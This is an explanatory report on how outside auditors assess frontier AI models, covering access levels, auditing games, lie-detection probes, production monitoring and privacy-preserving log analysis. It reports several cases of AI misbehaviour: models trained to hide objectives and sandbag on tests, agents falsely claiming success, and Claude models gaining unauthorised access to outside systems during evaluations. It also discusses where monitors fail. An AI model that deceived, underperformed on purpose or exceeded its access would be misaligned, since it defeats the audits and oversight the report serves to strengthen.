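| Access | What the auditor can reach | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Published documents and the released product | Checking the company's claims against its product |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Sets of test questions, and attacks written by people or other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | More precise estimates from fewer answers |
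| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the internals, run on the developer's servers, with no way to copy the weights | Nearly everything that white-box access allows |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | Attacks calculated from the internals, study of how the model works, and further training |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documentation and internal test results | Tracing a fault to its cause, and testing what the developer missed |
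| Staff and records of decisions | Interviews, minutes, logs and premises | Checking how the company works in practice |

The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" are not used consistently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count further training on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues treat it as requiring something close to white-box access. "Black-box" can mean querying only the released product, or it can also include versions from earlier in training, a version not trained to refuse, and the ability to turn the filters off. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help make a weapon would probably learn more by questioning the version that doesn't refuse than by studying the word probabilities of the released one.

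Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define that term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access and minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access and substantial information for a large jump in capability, and white-box access and comprehensive information when the decision to release depends on the result. They treat time separately. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. White-box access would have been much less useful in a week, because an auditor needs time to build and check the tools for using it.

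Information about how a developer made a model can't replace access to the finished model. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues point out in *Auditing AI* that the same training data can produce a hiring system that discriminates or one that doesn't. When Twitter published its recommendation algorithm, readers learned that half the posts a user saw came from accounts the user followed, but they couldn't work out how the trained system would treat a particular post. Cen and colleagues compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, which shows how the whole car behaves without an inspection of each part.

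Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. They also say that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That is too strong for language models, which may behave differently when they recognise a test. It also assumes that the developer passes on the model's real answers.

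### What each kind of audit needs

Mökander and colleagues assign a level of access to each of the three layers in their 2023 scheme, using a scale proposed by Koshiyama and colleagues. For an audit of the company, they ask for white-box access, the highest level, which covers premises, documents, staff, training data and the objectives the developer used in training. For an audit of the model, they ask for a middle level, at which the auditor can change the model's parameters and review how it learned but can't examine the company's procedures. For an audit of an application, they say black-box access is usually enough, sometimes with users' input data. Someone checking legal compliance may need only public information, such as the instructions for users.

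This sense of "white-box" is much broader than the usual one, which is access to a model's internals. An auditor checking a release decision needs the committee's minutes and the test logs, not the weights. A developer that shares its weights but not its minutes gives white-box access in the usual sense but makes a process audit impossible.

Brundage and colleagues propose that the more confident an auditor has to be, the more access it needs. At the lowest of their four levels of assurance, an auditor spends weeks or a few months with black-box access to several versions of a model and relies heavily on the company's statements, and the audit costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, the auditor gets grey-box access, internal records and interviews across several departments, and the audit costs $1 million or more. The top two levels require white-box access and continuous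 work at several million dollars a year, and in January 2026 nobody could yet provide them.

### The case against black-box audits

In 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that outside audits of the leading models had, as far as the public knew, mostly relied on black-box access. They compared this to judging software without access to its source code.

No number of good answers can prove that a model lacks a flaw, and an auditor who can only ask questions has to guess which ones to ask. An auditor with access to the model's gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer. This often finds strings of apparent gibberish that no person would have tried.

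Access to a model's internals might also give positive evidence of safety. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. The auditor could train a classifier to tell conservatives from liberals using the model's activations after users have revealed their views. If every classifier the auditor tries fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is stronger evidence than many even-handed answers, but it depends on how hard the auditor tried, because a better classifier might have found the signal.

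Further training can expose a skill that safety training has hidden but not removed. Outside-the-box information helps the auditor choose tests. It can also show whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, which matters if someone could get around the filter.

Most of the evidence for these arguments came from studies of individual techniques, which did not test whether auditors with more access would reach better conclusions. Researchers have since tested this with auditing games, in which one group gives a model a secret flaw and another tries to find it.

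### Searching for a hidden objective

In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective related to reward hacking. Three of the four teams that searched for the objective found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. The team that failed could only query the model, while a team that succeeded had its weights and training data, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

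The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from one model and a single team without internal access. Internal access also included both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, and the training data alone might have been nearly enough.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors a harder problem. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The auditors spent 160 hours of work questioning the models and applying simple detectors to their activations, and classified one of the five correctly. After 80 more hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. The detectors were more useful than questioning, but they also flagged models that were not deliberately underperforming.

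The same experiment is a good reason to let auditors train a model further. When the researchers trained the underperforming models on a single correct answer from the relevant test, every one recovered its full ability. Some honest models improved too, so the improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can still train it briefly and measure what it can do, without settling whether it was holding back. If a model was hiding its abilities for its own reasons, though, they might be harder to bring out.

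Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

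With ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. They used a second model to write many varied prompts for unusual kinds of query, such as supplying the first words of the audited model's answer or having it write the user's side of a conversation. Members of the public using a chat product can't normally make such queries, so even these black-box methods may need the developer's help.

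The tools that read or altered activations did less well. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The agent detected one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in only one of 16 attempts through conversation. It succeeded in eight with a tool that listed concepts active inside the model, and in 15 with two of the best black-box tools.

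Extra access can make an audit worse, even though an auditor is free to ignore it. The auditing agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested spent part of its limited budget on false leads, and it sometimes saw the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. They expect that more capable agents may make better use of such tools. The hidden behaviours in their study came from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that developed gradually in ordinary training.

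### Varying access, queries and computing together

None of these games measured how far more questions or more computing could make up for less access. Goyal and colleagues designed an experiment to do so. They chose an audit task for which they knew the right answers, then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out the audit. They varied three things:

- Access began with the model's output alone. It then added the raw score or probabilities behind the output, and then the activations of one hidden layer after another, working backwards from the output towards the input.
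- Data was the number of queries or, for language models, of conversations.
- Computing was the size of the probe.

They trained probes for every combination of the three and looked for combinations that performed equally well. If a probe with little access and many queries matches one with more access and few queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other. That trade is impossible if no number of queries makes up for the missing access. A better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the results are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

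**Estimating unfairness.** In the first task, the probe estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. For example, if a hiring classifier recommended 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap would be 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to each. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

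**Catching swapped answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision and still look plausible. The researchers scored the probe by AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), as in *EvalDetectBench*.

A probe given only the model's yes-or-no decision stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, probably because it retains traces of the real input that later layers have discarded. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped. However, the simulated developer passed on genuine activations from the wrong input and did not try to invent a matching set.

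The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

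Access to the hidden layer closest to the model's output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. One hidden layer and 100 conversations gave a score of 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 from 3,000 conversations with no hidden layers. One layer and 3,000 conversations gave 0.98. Using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The benefit of full access also depended on the model. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from Mistral when it used only the text of the reply. Full access raised the score by 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on the Mistral model, so a rule about access that suits one model could be too weak or needlessly strict for another.

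These scores are for the kind of lie the researchers had trained the probe on. They also tested it on unfamiliar kinds, such as a model falsely claiming not to know an answer after a user stated a harmful purpose. On these lies, the average score with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. A detector at 0.67 ranks an honest reply as more suspicious than a lie about a third of the time. For one unfamiliar kind of lie, the probe did no better than guessing on two of the models, and more access made the results worse. The probe had probably learned to spot signs of an instruction to lie, which are absent when a model lies for another reason.

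An auditor looking for deception in a new model doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure. It is too low for the auditor to rule out deception with a probe like this.

### From small experiments to frontier audits

The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and had fewer than a thousand parameters. They can show why a task needs a certain kind of access, and the reasons seem likely to hold for larger systems. An auditor can't tell from a yes-or-no answer which input produced it, however big the model is. The sizes of the effects probably won't carry over, so these experiments are a poor basis for deciding how many queries an audit of a frontier model requires.

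The finding that larger probes added little also doesn't show that auditors can manage with a small computing budget. The largest lie-detection probes had only around 30,000 parameters for each level of access, and an auditor of a frontier model needs computing mainly to run the model itself. A bigger token budget can change the result a great deal, as it did in the UK institute's simulated cyberattacks.

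Goyal and colleagues also had labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers, which an auditor of a new model usually lacks. Their trade-off charts show whichever of 64 runs did best on the test data, but a real auditor would not know which run to trust. They did not test the value of the main advantages in the games, which were weights, training data, documents and the chance to train the model further.

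The 2024 claim by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient therefore holds in a narrower form. Black-box access can be enough for a question about outputs, such as whether a product treats two groups equally. It is not enough to show that a developer passed on the right answers, and it worked badly for finding models that hid their abilities. But access to activations helps less than Casper and colleagues hoped, at least with current tools. Training data and the ability to train the model look more valuable, though the evidence comes from a handful of experiments.

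### Secrets, security and what an auditor can trade

Developers object, with reason, that deeper access could expose trade secrets and help attackers. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An auditor with a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition has also made developers more secretive about data and design, which makes auditing methods that need only queries more attractive.

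Goyal and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to open its model's internals could offer more queries or computing instead. This exchange works well for both sides when the auditor is estimating unfairness. In detecting familiar kinds of lies, 30 times as many conversations nearly made up for lack of access to a hidden layer. The exchange would not work for detecting swapped answers, because an auditor limited to yes-or-no outputs would learn nothing from a million of them.

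Queries also carry risk for the developer. With enough of them, an outsider can extract some of the training data or train a rival model on the answers, and Cen and colleagues think a cap may be appropriate. Giving a large allowance to a named auditor under contract is much safer than giving the same allowance to an anonymous customer.

When a question does require access to a model's internals, the auditor can often analyze them without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors run their own analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could write their programs against a mock version of the model and submit them to run on the real model. But some harmless-looking results, such as certain products of weights and activations, might let someone reconstruct part of the model. The developer would need a way to object to a request,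 and someone else would have to judge the objection.

Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Non-disclosure agreements and rules on conflicts of interest would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues argue that developers may lose more know-how through their own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to hire, than through auditors. The comparison is fair, but a developer chooses its employees and may not choose its auditor.

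Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on monitored company devices or in "clean rooms" like those in which prospective buyers examine a firm's confidential records before a merger. But if the developer can watch everything an auditor does on its laptops, it can learn the tests and prepare its next model for them, so Brundage and colleagues want to prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

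Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, might eventually hide the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Supervising visitors and preparing records also takes staff time, which is scarce just before a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer appoint one person to coordinate the audit, and that both sides use standard terms so they don't have to negotiate everything from scratch. If a developer still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as auditors in other fields do. The developer would then have more reason to offer a workable substitute, because it would know that refusing would count against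 it in the published report.

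## Monitoring outputs with access to the developer's records

Logs of a model's use after release are among the most useful records a developer can open to an auditor, because they contain what people actually asked and what the model answered. Mökander and colleagues place continuous monitoring among the audits of finished applications. They point out that it depends on a monitoring plan, and that only an audit of the company can verify that the developer has one.

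Nobody can read millions of conversations a day, so software does most of the monitoring, and the auditor's main task is to find out how well it works.

### From a log entry to a correction

Suppose a developer has promised that no more than 0.5% of its model's answers about medicines will contain a serious error. Its software logs every conversation, with the time, the model version and the active filters, and each day samples and scores 2,000 answers about medicines.

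There are three common ways to score an answer. A fixed rule, such as one that flags doses above a published maximum, gives the same result every time but misses errors no rule covers. A classifier, a model trained to make one kind of judgement, handles varied wording better. A general language model with written instructions can judge subtler matters, such as whether the answer ignored an allergy the user mentioned earlier, but it costs more and its verdicts can change with the wording of the instructions.

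The software then compares the result with the tolerance, the failure rate that the developer decided in advance to accept. If the developer set the tolerance after seeing the results, it could always choose one it had met.

At an error rate of exactly 0.5%, the daily sample will contain ten errors on average, but on some days it will contain more by chance, so the developer sets the alert threshold higher than ten. If the threshold is 20 errors, a model exactly at the tolerance will trigger an alert about once a year. A model whose error rate has doubled to 1% will trigger one on about half of all days, so the developer should normally learn of the problem within a day or two.

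After an alert, people read the flagged answers, decide whether the errors are real and work out when they began. The developer corrects the model or its filters, and reports the problem and the correction to its managers and the auditor. The next few samples show whether the correction worked.

Software can also detect changes in what users send. A classifier that worked well on last year's conversations may do badly on this year's. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a method for detecting such shifts on four safety classifiers. The method detected 91.5% of the shifts and raised a false alarm in 5.6% of the control runs (2% to 9.5% depending on the classifier). After an alarm, the auditor should ask the developer to remeasure the classifier's error rates.

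### Choosing which conversations to read

| Sampling | How the developer or auditor chooses | What the sample can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every conversation has the same chance | The overall rate of fairly common failures | Rare harms hardly ever turn up |
| Risk-weighted | Riskier groups have a higher, known chance | Rates within the risky groups, and a rough overall rate after weighting | One find in a thinly sampled group can swing the total |
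| Triggered | Staff pull the records related to a complaint, alert or incident | The cause and extent of a known problem | It gives no rate for ordinary use |

Random sampling works well for the medicine example because errors there are fairly common, but it often misses rare harms. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations a day, and in 100 of them it gives real help with a violent crime. A daily random sample of 10,000 conversations will contain none of those 100 on about nine days out of ten.

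Risk-weighted sampling improves the auditor's chance of finding harmful conversations. Suppose software can pick out the 100,000 conversations that touch on dangerous subjects, and that these include 60 of the 100 harmful ones. The auditor reads 9,000 of them and 1,000 of the other 9.9 million. The auditor will find about five harmful conversations in the risky group. Each represents about 11, which gives a fair estimate of the 60. But each conversation read from the larger group represents 9,900. Finding one harmful conversation there would raise the estimate for the whole day by 9,900, and finding none would give the auditor almost no information about the 40 that exist.

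Triggered sampling starts from an event. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and identified six affected runs in three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that in each incident a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems.

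A review like this can establish what happened and how far it spread, but it can miss incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reported in September that the AI agents Anthropic used to search those transcripts had overlooked a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

### Ten thousand flags, ninety of them right

Using software to read every conversation avoids the sampling problem, but most of the conversations it flags can be harmless. If 100 of the same 10 million conversations a day are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will flag about 90 harmful conversations and 10,000 harmless ones each day.

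- Harmful conversations flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- Harmless conversations flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Total flags: about 10,090, of which 90, or 0.9%, are right

If a reviewer needs three minutes for each flag, reading them all takes about 500 hours, or a full working day for 63 people. More than 99 of every 100 conversations they read will be harmless. This happens even with a good monitor, because harmful conversations are so rare that a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false flags than correct ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

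The number of flags is therefore a poor guide to the amount of harm. An auditor who knows the monitor's error rates can correct for them:

harmful share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example this gives (0.1009% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), which is 0.001%, or the correct 100 conversations a day. But if the auditor thought the false-flag rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the formula would give about 1,200. An error of 0.01 percentage points makes the estimate 12 times too high, so for rare harms a count that people have confirmed is much safer than a corrected rate.

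Developers reduce the reviewers' load by adding stages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade in which a probe that needs little compute reads the model's activations first, and a language model that needs more compute judges the cases that score between two thresholds. Suppose that in the example a second stage keeps 90% of the right flags and only 1% of the wrong ones. Reviewers would then see only about 181 flags a day, 81 of them right, but the catch rate would fall from 90% to 81%. These figures hold only if the stages make different mistakes. If the second stage misjudges the same harmless conversations as the first, most of the wrong flags will remain.

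The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's wider search, a two-stage sweep, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, or 2.3 million for each of the four incidents. It says Anthropic used its own models and interpretability tools to work out what had happened, and took until August to find an incident from January. The transcripts came from tests rather than customer conversations, but customer traffic is no easier to search.

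The choice of monitor can matter more than the size of the review team. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success on a task they have failed. On one benchmark, a purpose-built detector found 72% of these false successes by flagging 10% of the runs, and half its flags were right. The best language-model judge found 13% with as many flags, apparently because the judges gave too much weight to the agent's own claim to have finished. At a 5% flag rate, the figures were 51% and 6%. The detector's results imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes, and a much smaller share of its flags would be right if the problem were rarer.

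False flags also affect some users more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in one chemistry set and 26% of those in a harder one. A monitor with an average false-flag rate of 0.1% across all users could therefore still be nearly unusable for professional chemists. Its reviewers could also be in the habit of dismissing flags about chemistry, where a dangerous request might be.

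### Estimating what the monitor missed

In the example, the monitor missed ten harmful conversations among the almost 10 million it did not flag. An auditor who reads 10,000 of the unflagged conversations at random has about a 1% chance of finding at least one of the ten. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 2.6 million.

An auditor who finds no harmful conversations in a random sample of 10,000 unflagged ones still cannot distinguish a monitor that catches 90% of harmful conversations from one that catches 3%. By the rule of thumb for a test with no failures, the sample shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3,000 of all the unflagged conversations were harmful. If 3,000 were harmful, the monitor would have caught 90 of 3,090, or 3%.

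Planting known cases is a better method. The auditor writes, say, 200 conversations that a competent reviewer would call harmful, and feeds them into the live stream without telling the staff who handle the flags. If the monitor flags 180, its estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. If reviewers confirm 90 real cases in a day, dividing by 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 harmful conversations that day, ten of which the monitor missed.

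This works only if the planted cases resemble the real ones. If real offenders are more careful than the auditor, and the monitor catches 45% of their conversations instead of 90%, there are 200 harmful conversations a day and the auditor can't tell from the results. The auditor can reduce this risk by building cases from past incidents, varying their language and disguise, and reporting a separate catch rate for each type. Like the auditor's other tests, the cases have to stay secret.

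Testing a monitor on a published set of examples takes less work than planting cases in the live stream. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a dataset of behaviours that threaten the integrity of tests, which the UK's AI Security Institute has used to measure how reliably different monitors detect them. Such examples test only the monitor, whereas planted cases also test whether the logging works, whether the alert reaches anyone and whether the reviewer makes the right decision.

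A second monitor of a different design can also catch cases that the first one misses. In the study of false successes, the detector's scores correlated only moderately with the language model's (0.41), and each caught some cases that the other missed. Outside tests have found gaps in developers' monitors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes these monitors as catching many harmful actions but varying in quality.

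### Checking the scores, the thresholds and the outcomes

An auditor with access to the logs should first have people label a sample of the logged items without seeing the monitor's decisions, then compare their labels with those decisions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) is a good example of this method from a different field. It estimated the share of security rules people write for a coding agent that are backed by one of the agent's built-in controls. An automatic classifier put the share at 16.6%. Two people then labeled 180 items, 60 from each of the three groups the classifier had sorted them into. Weighting their labels by group size gave a share of 4.4%. The classifier had found every rule that the people accepted as having a control, but only 35% of the rules it picked out were right.

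Most of the difference came from how strictly people defined a match, so a larger sample would not have removed it. An auditor has to agree with the developer on what counts as a failure before anyone starts scoring.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. It also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by 65%. These are among the few published measurements from production traffic, and OpenAI warned that its prevalence estimates might change substantially as its definitions and methods developed. Even experts may disagree about whether an answer is satisfactory. Clinicians who judged the model's answers agreed with each other 71% to 77% of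 the time.

An auditor could test the 65% figure by taking conversations from before and after the update, scoring both sets with the same version of the monitor, and having clinicians score part of each set without knowing which set a conversation came from. Because clinicians disagree that much, the auditor could probably confirm a large improvement but not distinguish 60% from 65%.

The second check is for changes to the monitor's thresholds. A developer can halve the number of flagged conversations by raising the score at which its monitor flags them, without making the model any safer. The auditor needs a dated list of every change to the threshold, the tolerance and the scoring instructions, including who approved each change and why. The people responsible for a product's growth should not be able to make these changes alone. If the developer keeps the raw scores, the auditor can apply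 last year's threshold to this year's conversations and see how much of a reported improvement remains.

The auditor then takes a random sample of flags, plus all the most severe ones, and looks up when someone read each flag, what they decided, what the developer changed and whether the problem came back. If the monitor raises 10,090 flags a day and the reviewers can read 2,000, the auditor should find out what happens to the other 8,090. The developer may have a good method for choosing which flags to read, or it may let the unread ones expire.

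An auditor could also work backwards from known harms. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. For each case, the auditor could compare the date of the first harmful conversation with the dates of the first flag and the first action. Such a report covers only misuse the company detected, so the auditor would add cases that came to light through police, victims or other sources.

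All this has to happen before the developer deletes its logs. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to monitor abuse of its programming interface for up to 30 days, so an auditor who visits once a year would find most of the year's conversations deleted. To avoid this, the auditor can draw a sample every month, or the developer can keep a random sample in secure storage until the auditor has scored it.

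### Studying conversations without reading them

Developers have good reasons not to let outsiders read their users' conversations, which may contain medical details, legal troubles or company secrets. In December 2024 Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to study conversations in bulk without people reading them. It works in several steps:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
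2. Software groups similar answers and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model writes a title and a short description of each group.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

The analyst sees only the descriptions and the numbers. On 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics were already known, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

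Clio is good at finding patterns that no single conversation reveals. In one case it grouped many accounts' requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless on its own, but they turned out to be part of a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. For safety work of this kind, Anthropic switches off some of the privacy protections and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. An outside researcher who receives only the privacy-protected results can't trace them.

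Anthropic also used Clio to examine its safety classifiers. A Claude model scored how concerning each conversation was, and the team compared the average score for each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements revealed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and discussions of combat in Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But the team judged the classifiers against the Claude model's scores, so the comparison can't reveal harm that both systems miss. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

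In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders use the system, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote the questions and Anthropic ran them. No team saw a conversation. Anthropic could review the teams' work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study and gave its reasons, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). It also dropped all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

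The main weakness was the wording of the questions, and mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The teams tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude traffic. If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even when there is none. Anthropic therefore advises against using these groups to measure how often a harm occurs, and adds that its published accuracy figures apply to the topics of conversations, not to judgements about how the model behaved. An auditor could use such a tool to identify kinds of problems, but should then count them with a classifier whose error rates are known.

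The privacy of the results is also disputed. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's data and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical conversations. They showed that an outsider who could add conversations to the data could extract a target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and that the automatic privacy check missed major leaks. They argue that the Imperial test did not consider this kind of attacker. Anthropic replies in its threat model that someone planting conversations would know neither the research question nor the period under study, and that the effort would far outweigh the reward.

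Anthropic is probably right that the attack is hard to carry out on the live service, but Clio's design sets no mathematical limit on what a determined attacker could learn. Google's *Urania* (2025) sets one through differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen randomness so that the published results would be almost the same whether or not any particular conversation was in the data. (Kairouz works at Google Research, so *CLIOPATRA* is partly a critique of a competitor.) In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google used Urania to study requests for AI-generated images without viewing individual images or conversations. The paper reports that evaluators had preferred Urania's summaries to those of a method without the guarantee. *SHIP* (2026) offers the same kind of guarantee for structured results, and tests such systems by having an AI agent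 answer questions from the published summaries alone.

Differential privacy ensures that the results barely depend on any one conversation, so they can't reveal that one conversation went badly wrong. It can help an auditor learn what a million people use a model for, but not find the ten cases that the monitor missed.

### Traffic that the monitor never sees

A catch rate applies only to the conversations the monitor reads. The 2026 pilot included no data from Anthropic's team, enterprise or API customers, who may give the model its most consequential work. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their data.

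Until recently, a developer could check such a customer's traffic only one interaction at a time. Both leading developers now say this is not enough, because a sophisticated attacker can spread the work over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with its Fable 5 model for this reason, but many customers in regulated industries objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise, which the company planned to phase in from autumn 2026. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software analyses them over a rolling period, and any flags go to the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to review them.

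OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, in which OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer decides whether to share more.

These arrangements protect customers better than ordinary logging does, but they leave an auditor of the developer with little to check. The auditor can count the alerts, but can't score the conversations again or find out what the customer did about a flag without asking each customer. The auditor could partly work around this by opening an account with the same settings, sending it planted cases, including some that spread one attack over several sessions, and checking whether the right alerts arrive. This would test detection without exposing anyone's data, but it would not show how real customers respond.

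Other gaps arise by mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled would-be attackers. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report in which the company disclosed the gap.

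Developers' own use of their models can also go unmonitored. After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. An auditor would want a list of the internal uses that are still not covered.

Auditors could find gaps like these by using the records of each model's computing use that developers keep separately for billing and planning. For each route, the auditor can compare the number of exchanges in those records with the number the monitor scored. A route with 133 million exchanges and no scores would stand out even if no one at the company had mentioned it.

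## Detecting changes in a model from outside

An auditor without the developer's records can still track changes in a model by sending it the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing the answers. Customers, journalists and academics do this too, because it requires only black-box access. An auditor who has the developer's help can use the same method to check what the developer says about its updates.

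The auditor might write 500 requests that a cautious model should usually refuse, and send all of them on the same day each week. For every run, the auditor records the exact model name, the route (an app or the programming interface), the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the length limit, how much reasoning the model may do, and the temperature (how much chance enters into the choice of each word). The auditor also keeps the full answers for later rescoring.

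An auditor's testing routine can produce differences in a model's answers. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers had chatbots score the same presidential actions day after day. Every model's scores differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The researchers suspect the cause was the order of the questions, which varied from day to day, since another day of news could hardly have changed a judgement of events months or years old. An auditor can avoid this problem by sending each prompt in a new conversation.

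### When a drop is more than chance

Suppose the model refused 80% of the 500 prompts in one run and 74% in the next. The usual test compares the gap with the gaps that chance alone would produce:

- Refusal rate for both runs together: 77%
- Standard error of the gap: √(0.77 × 0.23 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.027
- z = (0.80 − 0.74) ÷ 0.0266 ≈ 2.3

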